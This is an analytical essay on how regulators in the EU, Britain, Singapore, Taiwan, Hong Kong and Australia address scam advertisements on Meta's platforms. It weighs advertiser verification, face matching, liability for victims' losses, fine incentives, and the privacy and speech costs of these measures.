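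On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced its preliminary view that Meta had breached this duty on Facebook and Instagram. It found that millions of scam advertisements had generated billions of impressions in the EU, and that Meta had not properly assessed how severe or probable the risk was. The Commission said Meta had paid too little attention to scammers' recurring tactics, such as AI-generated or manipulated media in which a public figure seems to have profited from an investment. These advertisements typically lead to a fraudulent page that may ask for payment details.

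The Commission criticised Meta for lacking adequate measures to detect the fake accounts that scammers create, often automatically, to post large numbers of advertisements. It also criticised Meta for not giving users adequate tools to report the scams they recognised.

Meta identified the risk in its first four annual assessments, but according to the Commission, the risk remained largely unchanged. A company can accurately describe a risk every year and still keep the business that causes it, because an assessment costs a few salaries, while blocking suspicious advertisers reduces revenue.

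The Commission suggested remedies including advertiser verification, better training and resources for reviewers, and exchanging warning signs with banks and other trusted organisations. It also wants users to be able to report many suspected scams easily, which would help the trusted flaggers whom Meta limits to 20 links per report. Meta does not have to adopt these measures and could propose others.

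Meta "firmly" rejected the findings. It told the Associated Press that it had removed 159 million scam advertisements and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). Those removals don't resolve the Commission's objection, which concerns the advertisements that people saw.

The Commission's totals are also hard to judge without knowing how many advertisements people see overall. If 250 million people in the EU each saw 50 advertisements a day, they would see about 4.6 trillion a year, and five billion scam impressions would be only about 0.1% of them. Losses could still be large, since one convincing advertisement can cost a victim their savings. But the share would be far smaller than suggested by Meta's leaked estimate of 15 billion higher-risk scam advertisements a day worldwide.

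If the Commission confirms its findings, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. That revenue exceeded $200 billion in 2025, so the maximum fine would be more than $12 billion. Before a decision, Meta can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. The case began in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach this preliminary stage.

In *Meta fails to effectively tackle scams as EU Commission confirms consumer concerns*, the consumer federation BEUC welcomed the Commission's findings and asked it to investigate TikTok and Google as well. BEUC's own test supports that request, since TikTok also left up many of the advertisements BEUC reported.

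### Britain's unfinished rules on scam advertisements

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 has separate duties for ordinary posts and paid advertisements. In *Social Media*, a written answer to Parliament, the technology minister Narayan (2026) explained that the Act lists certain frauds as "priority offences". Services must prevent users from encountering such content, remove it swiftly if it appears and manage the risk. These duties already apply to posts, but the duties on paid advertisements are not yet in force. If a video like the fake Ronaldo endorsement appeared in Britain as both a post and an advertisement, the duties in force would cover only the post.

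On 10 July 2026 the regulator, Ofcom (2026), proposed nearly 40 measures to fill this gap. They would apply to the largest social media and search services. A social media service would qualify if it had 34 million British users and a system that recommends content. The threshold would be seven million if users could also forward content to one another.

Under the draft, a platform would have to identify features of advertisements and accounts that suggest fraud and use them to find fraudsters. It would have to check that people who open an advertising account work for the business they claim to represent, and that anyone advertising financial services may legally do so. It would also have to ban fraudulent advertisers and stop them from returning.

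In the draft, Ofcom also wants platforms that offer AI tools for generating advertisements to test them for ways fraudsters could misuse them, and to fix the weaknesses. In *Bouck v. Meta*, a journalist found that Meta's tool added its own sales pitches to an advertisement promising implausible returns. Testing of this kind should catch such additions.

User reports remain part of the plan because some advertisements will get past every check. Platforms would have to open a dedicated channel for expert organisations and give them a searchable library of advertisements. Ofcom's *Consultation at a glance* also includes appeals for advertisers who lose their accounts, which would reduce the harm from mistaken bans.

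The proposals do not bind platforms yet. The consultation closed on 2 October, and the government backed the proposals on 1 December, according to Business Quarter's *Technology platforms face renewed fraud scrutiny* (2026). Ofcom expects to publish its final decisions by mid-2027, and Parliament must then approve the codes. Which? complained that this timetable "leaves consumers unprotected until 2027 at the earliest". Ofcom had already told platforms that they could start making improvements immediately.

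Once the codes apply, breaches could bring fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The Act treats a platform that follows the recommended measures as complying with the relevant duty. This gives honest companies certainty, but a platform could follow every measure, still show many scams, and face no penalty under that duty.

The Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank, criticised the Act's whole approach in its response to Ofcom's work plan (FIPR, 2026). It argues that the Act lets technology providers design the solutions and does little to regulate the business models that cause much of the harm. Checks on advertisers partly answer this criticism because they regulate the advertising business itself, but the draft still lets platforms profit from ads that get past the checks. Ofcom also proposes performance targets for moderation,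 and their effect will depend largely on whether they measure harm or only how quickly staff work through a queue.

Ofcom says the measures could be expensive but are worthwhile. It estimates that victims in Britain lose over £200 million a year on average to scam advertisements, or about 0.5% of the £40.5 billion digital advertising market. If the measures halved those losses, they would save victims about £100 million a year. The benefits would be larger if they included victims' distress and the damage to honest advertisers, which are harder to value in money.

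### Orders to use a particular technology

In September 2025, Singapore's police ordered Meta under the Online Criminal Harms Act to act against Facebook advertisements, accounts and pages impersonating senior government figures. The order required Meta to strengthen its face recognition and give priority to reports from users in Singapore. Meta could be fined up to S$1 million for breaking the order, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the breach continued after a conviction.

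The government later told Reuters that it would broaden its existing measures, including some that require facial recognition to counter the impersonation of public figures, according to the investigation that Carrier Management republished. It also asked Meta to formally explain the scams on its platforms.

An order to run a face-matching system is much easier to enforce than a duty to reduce risk, because the police can check whether the system is running and whose faces it covers. It can also give a company a clearer legal reason to process faces than an optional programme would. But the order protects only the people it covers. If government figures appeared in 10% of scam advertisements, perfect matching of their faces would remove at most 10% of the advertisements, and less if fraudsters switched to impersonating doctors or business leaders.

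Meta could also comply by setting a matching threshold so strict that its system recognised only the clearest copies. The police could test for this by submitting harmless advertisements with altered versions of enrolled faces and counting how many got through. Without such a test, outsiders may be unable to tell a working system from a nearly useless one.

Laws change more slowly than fakes, so a law that required a particular detector could leave platforms running a tool that no longer worked. AI-media detectors need constant retraining, but face matching should keep working as deepfakes improve.

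Britain has been cautious about requiring proactive detection of fraud. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on intimate image abuse, published in May, recommended hash matching, which compares uploads with the fingerprints of known images. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) on additional safety measures, published on 16 November, extended hash matching to terrorism content and recommended technology that can find previously unidentified images of child sexual abuse.

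Ofcom had also proposed automated detection of fraud in June 2025, but fraud detection doesn't appear among the decisions it listed in November. Instead, Ofcom promised to consult in spring 2027 on technology for "a broader range of harms". In July it had said it also intended to propose proactive technology against scam advertisements. A fraudulent endorsement is harder to specify than a known illegal image, because the same words and face may appear in a genuine endorsement.

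The consumer group Which? supported the fraud proposal, arguing that there is too much fraudulent content for manual reporting to work. This argument is convincing because few victims report and platforms refuse many valid reports. However, it is not evidence that any particular technology is accurate enough, and requiring platforms to remove whatever a weak classifier flags would harm many honest users.

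### Taiwan makes Meta verify its advertisers

Taiwan has the best-documented experience with advertiser verification. In 2023, after a sharp rise in investment scam advertisements, it passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify advertisers of financial products. Regulators privately told Meta that it also had to respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but over the following months it didn't address the problem to the government's satisfaction.

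In 2024 Taiwan's regulators demanded that Meta and other large platforms verify all advertisers. Meta's staff wrote that the company would be fined $180,000 for every unverified scam advertisement it ran. They calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta then rushed to verify its advertisers before the deadlines.

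The staff's calculation is plausible. They estimated that about 18% of Meta's advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke at least one of the company's rules against false advertising or banned products. This implies total advertising revenue there of about $1.9 billion. If Meta kept 40% of that as profit, about 4,200 fines would equal a year's profit there.

Taiwan's digital ministry says that stricter regulation over the past year reduced investment scam advertisements by 96% and identity impersonation advertisements by 94%. In Meta's own tests, the immediate effect of verification was up to 29%. The figures are compatible because Taiwan did much more than require verification. It also built an AI system to scan advertisements on Meta's platform, opened a portal where citizens report fraud, and worked with companies to detect scams.

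If verification alone removed 29% of investment scam advertisements, the other measures would have had to remove about 94% of the remainder to reach the ministry's figure. That is possible, but the ministry's count may depend on what its scanner and portal can detect, and fraudsters may have learned to avoid them. The 29% is therefore better evidence about verification than the 96%, which describes the whole Taiwanese programme. Nobody has published a test that separates the effects of the fines and the scanning.

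Taiwan fined Meta about $590,000 in 2025 for four violations. The total could be low because Meta mostly complied or because the authorities caught few breaches. In either case, Meta changed its behaviour because it expected fines, not because it had already paid large ones.

### Where the blocked advertisements went

Meta lets advertisers target several countries at once. When a fraudster failed verification for Taiwan, Meta's algorithms showed the same ads more often to people elsewhere. Much of the lost revenue came back this way, and "this would go for harm as well," according to a document from March 2025.

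The reduction in one country therefore overstates the worldwide benefit. If verification prevents 29 of every 100 scam ad showings in Taiwan but 20 of them reappear in other countries, the world total falls by only nine. Meta's documents, as Reuters describes them, don't include the share that moved, so the net effect is unknown.

Meta staff concluded that verification would only relocate scams unless the company enforced it worldwide. Briefing notes for Mark Zuckerberg warned that regulators in the newly affected countries would probably crack down too, though Reuters couldn't determine whether he saw the notes. The risk of relocating scams is a good argument for common rules across a large market such as the EU, but a weaker one against a national rule, because a country that declines to act may receive the advertisements its neighbours block.

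A rule that covers only the largest services may push some scams onto smaller ones. Safety professionals told Gurley and Allen that fraudsters constantly test which platforms suit their tactics, so platforms are in effect competing to frustrate them.

### What worldwide verification would cost Meta

Meta estimated that verifying every advertiser would cost about $2 billion, and that blocking unverified advertisers could cost up to 4.8% of its revenue, or about $7.9 billion a year based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. The documents also indicate that Meta could introduce verification in less than six weeks in any country where it operates. The main obstacle was therefore money. The lost revenue would come partly from fraudsters and partly from honest businesses that couldn't or wouldn't complete the check.

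Meta also consulted a company that verifies advertisers for Google, which quoted at least $20 per advertiser. One document describes the price as too high, while Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said that the company's process took too long. Managers also worried that fewer advertisers might pay for "Verified for Business", a badge programme that costs up to $349.99 a month, if everybody had to prove their identity.

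Stone argues that verification is "not a silver bullet" and works best alongside "other, higher-impact tools". Meta's measured 29% supports his view, as do the fake documents that fraudsters already make with AI. A verified company can also run a scam, and a hijacked account may have passed its check years earlier.

Verifying advertisers' identities makes other enforcement more effective, because without it a banned advertiser can return with a new email address and a new name. Suppose a fraudster earns $20 an hour and needs $1 for a new account and $200 for a usable false identity. The fraudster would recover the cost of the account alone in three minutes, but would need about ten hours to recover the cost of both. Gurley and Allen's interviewees similarly describe the aim as making fraud not worth the effort rather than preventing all of it.

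Meta's documents show the company preparing to delay such rules. Its "playbook" advises staff to offer regulators a voluntary programme and ask for time to let it work. After six months, the plan is to require verification from "new and risky" advertisers. If regulators still impose a general mandate, the playbook advises staff to keep asking for extensions. Stone disputes that Meta has tried to stall or weaken regulation.

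In Hong Kong, Meta staff helped draft a voluntary "anti-scam charter", which Google also signed. A Meta lobbyist wrote that regulators had relaxed rules that would have required verification of financial advertisers, and that the final text contained no new commitments. The regulators replied that the authorities involved in the charter have no power to require verification. A voluntary commitment can still be useful, but a regulator that accepts one needs a measure of success and a date for checking it.

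Verified sources provided 55% of Meta's advertising revenue in 2024. If that share had reached Meta's current target of 90% in 2025, unverified advertisers would still have brought in more than $20 billion that year. That is more than the $16 billion Meta once projected it would earn in 2024 from scams and banned goods combined, so Meta could meet its target without verifying any fraudulent advertisers.

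### Russmedia and checks before publication

Data protection law may also require a platform to check some advertisements. In *Russmedia*, the EU ruling on the fake advertisement for sexual services, the Romanian site that published the advertisement removed it within an hour of the woman's complaint, but other websites had already copied it with her photographs.

The site had acted quickly by the standard of an ordinary notice rule, but the court treated it as jointly responsible for the personal data in the advertisement, partly because its terms let it use and distribute what people posted for its own commercial purposes. The site must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, before publishing them, and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse to publish the advertisement unless the advertiser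 can show that the person explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. The site must also take security measures to stop others from copying such advertisements.

This rule comes closer to solving the problem of consent than most rules on impersonation. It puts the burden of showing consent on the person who wants to publish, who should have the evidence, instead of waiting for a report from a victim who may not know that the advertisement exists. A system that only scanned the photographs could not have checked for consent, because the photographs were real.

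The duty concerns sensitive data, however, and an AI clone of a footballer recommending a game may not reveal any. An advertisement that impersonates a doctor isn't necessarily covered either, since a doctor's profession isn't information about their own health. It is also uncertain how far the reasoning extends to social networks, because their terms and their role in distributing posts differ. The ruling is final on the questions the Romanian court asked, but future cases will have to settle these limits.

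### Making platforms share the losses

A platform that had to repay victims would have a financial reason to use whatever methods work, even if no regulator specified them. In one internal analysis, Meta estimated the cost at up to $9.3 billion if Europe and Britain made it liable for its users' scam losses.

Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms in Britain have had to reimburse most victims who were tricked into sending a bank transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the cost. The platform where the fraud began pays nothing under this rule. The payment firms therefore have the strongest incentive to prevent the loss, but they can't remove the advertisement that led to it.

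The EU's planned payment services regulation would move some of the cost of impersonation fraud to platforms. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on its main terms in November 2025. Banks would have to refund customers deceived by fraudsters posing as their bank. A platform that had been told about the fraudulent content and hadn't removed it would have to reimburse the bank. The rules don't apply yet, because a long transition period follows their entry into force.

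This liability still begins with a notice, so it gives platforms more reason to handle reports well than to detect impersonation themselves. It might also give them another reason to avoid learning what is on their services. But a bank that has refunded hundreds of customers has more money and motivation to pursue a claim than a single victim, and it can send a notice early to protect a later claim. The agreement also requires advertisers of financial services to show the largest platforms that they are authorised, or exempt, in the country concerned. This requirement applies before publication, as in Taiwan's first law.

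Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, requires businesses in designated sectors to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, disrupt, report and respond to scams. Penalties for a serious breach can exceed A$50 million. Victims can seek compensation from a business that failed to meet its duties, and several businesses may share the loss. The framework applies to a platform only after the government designates its sector, and a code for that sector can add detailed duties.

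The Australian law also protects businesses for up to 28 days when they disrupt a suspicious activity, in good faith and proportionately, while they investigate it. A platform could therefore pause a doubtful advertisement with little risk that the advertiser would sue. Honest advertisers would be harmed by the pause, so the rule is fair only if platforms investigate quickly.

A platform that had to reimburse every loss might reject small advertisers it was unsure about, and some people might take less care if they expected a refund. Sharing the losses according to fault, as Australia intends, reduces both problems but makes every claim harder to prove, because the victim has to show what the platform should have done.

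### Fines that cost less than the scams earn

Meta expected fines of up to $1 billion for scam advertisements. A November 2024 document, quoted in the Pulitzer Prizes reprint, put Meta's income from scam advertisements with higher legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, or about $1 billion every 52 days. The document says this income almost certainly exceeds "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads."

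The comparison is worse than it looks, because another document treats fines as certain. If Meta expects to pay $1 billion whatever it does, the fine gives it no reason to remove the next scam. The incentive depends on how much the penalty falls when the company removes more. Taiwan's penalty applied to each advertisement, so it rose with every violation. If a scam advertisement earned Meta $500, a $180,000 fine would make it unprofitable once the chance of being fined exceeded about 0.3%.

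Penalties that large can also hurt honest advertisers. If Taiwan detected one in ten unverified scam advertisements, an advertiser worth $500 to Meta would be too risky to accept when the chance of fraud was above 2.8%. Meta would then turn away many honest small businesses with incomplete documents. Taiwan reduced this danger by fining platforms for unverified scams, so Meta could safely accept doubtful advertisers by checking them first.

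The EU's maximum fine is much larger than the $1 billion that Meta expected. If a fifth of the roughly $7 billion a year from high-risk scam advertisements came from the EU, Meta would earn $5.6 billion there during a four-year case. A $12 billion fine would outweigh that if its probability were above 47%. The Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, imposed on X in December 2025, was only €120 million. It was partly for selling "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who was behind the accounts.

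Regulation has influenced Meta. In October 2024, executives presented Zuckerberg with a plan to focus on countries where the company feared regulatory action soon. Meta then set targets to cut the share of its revenue that comes from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from its estimate of 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. These gradual targets suggest that the expected penalties pushed Meta to reduce the problem, but not to give up the revenue quickly.

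### Privacy, anonymity, speech and small platforms

Verification creates a store of identity documents that hackers could steal and use for impersonation. A platform can reduce this risk by having a specialist check the document and report only whether the person passed, though the specialist then becomes a target. Advertisers give up less privacy than ordinary users would, since most already pay by card or bank transfer. Face matching raises a harder problem because it can process the faces of people who never advertised or agreed to anything.

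Anonymity matters most for people who could be punished for what they say. A public register of account owners would have greatly helped the Vietnamese network that reported government critics as impostors. This risk is a strong objection to verifying everyone who posts, but a weaker one to verifying advertisers. A platform can also verify an advertiser's identity without publishing it. Regulators often want users to see some of the information, and showing an advertiser's country would usually reveal less than showing a name.

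Some advertisers also need protection, such as an exiled activist who may fear that a government will demand the platform's records. Since 2018, Meta has required political advertisers in the United States to provide identity documents and confirm an American address, so they already face this risk. Ofcom's separate draft rules for ordinary users are less strict. They would require the largest platforms to let adults filter out unverified accounts, but people could still post anonymously.

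Duties to act early can also suppress lawful speech, because when software removes a parody before publication, no audience sees it and can notice the mistake. Ofcom's *Fraudulent Advertising Codes Consultation* (2026) sets out in an annex several principles that the Online Safety Act requires Ofcom to weigh when it writes its codes. A duty to weigh speech helps only if someone can challenge the result, and quick appeals matter more in practice. A rule limited to paid advertisements also puts less speech at risk than one covering every post.

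Small platforms have less money for these checks, and many don't control their own advertising. Gurley and Allen's interviewees explained that a site that uses an outside advertising network sees only a small part of the data and depends on what other companies share. Ofcom's draft lets such a service use all reasonable endeavours to adopt a similar measure when it can't implement the original. The EU's risk duties and Ofcom's advertising rules apply only to services above a certain size, whereas the *Russmedia* duties have no size threshold.

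The cost of verifying each advertiser is a problem for large platforms too. If a check costs $20, it takes a fifth of the revenue from a bakery that spends $100 a year on ads. Platforms could let new advertisers spend a small amount, say $50, before verification. A fraudster who wanted to spend $5,000 without being verified would then need 100 accounts, which the platform might detect through shared devices, payment cards and web addresses.
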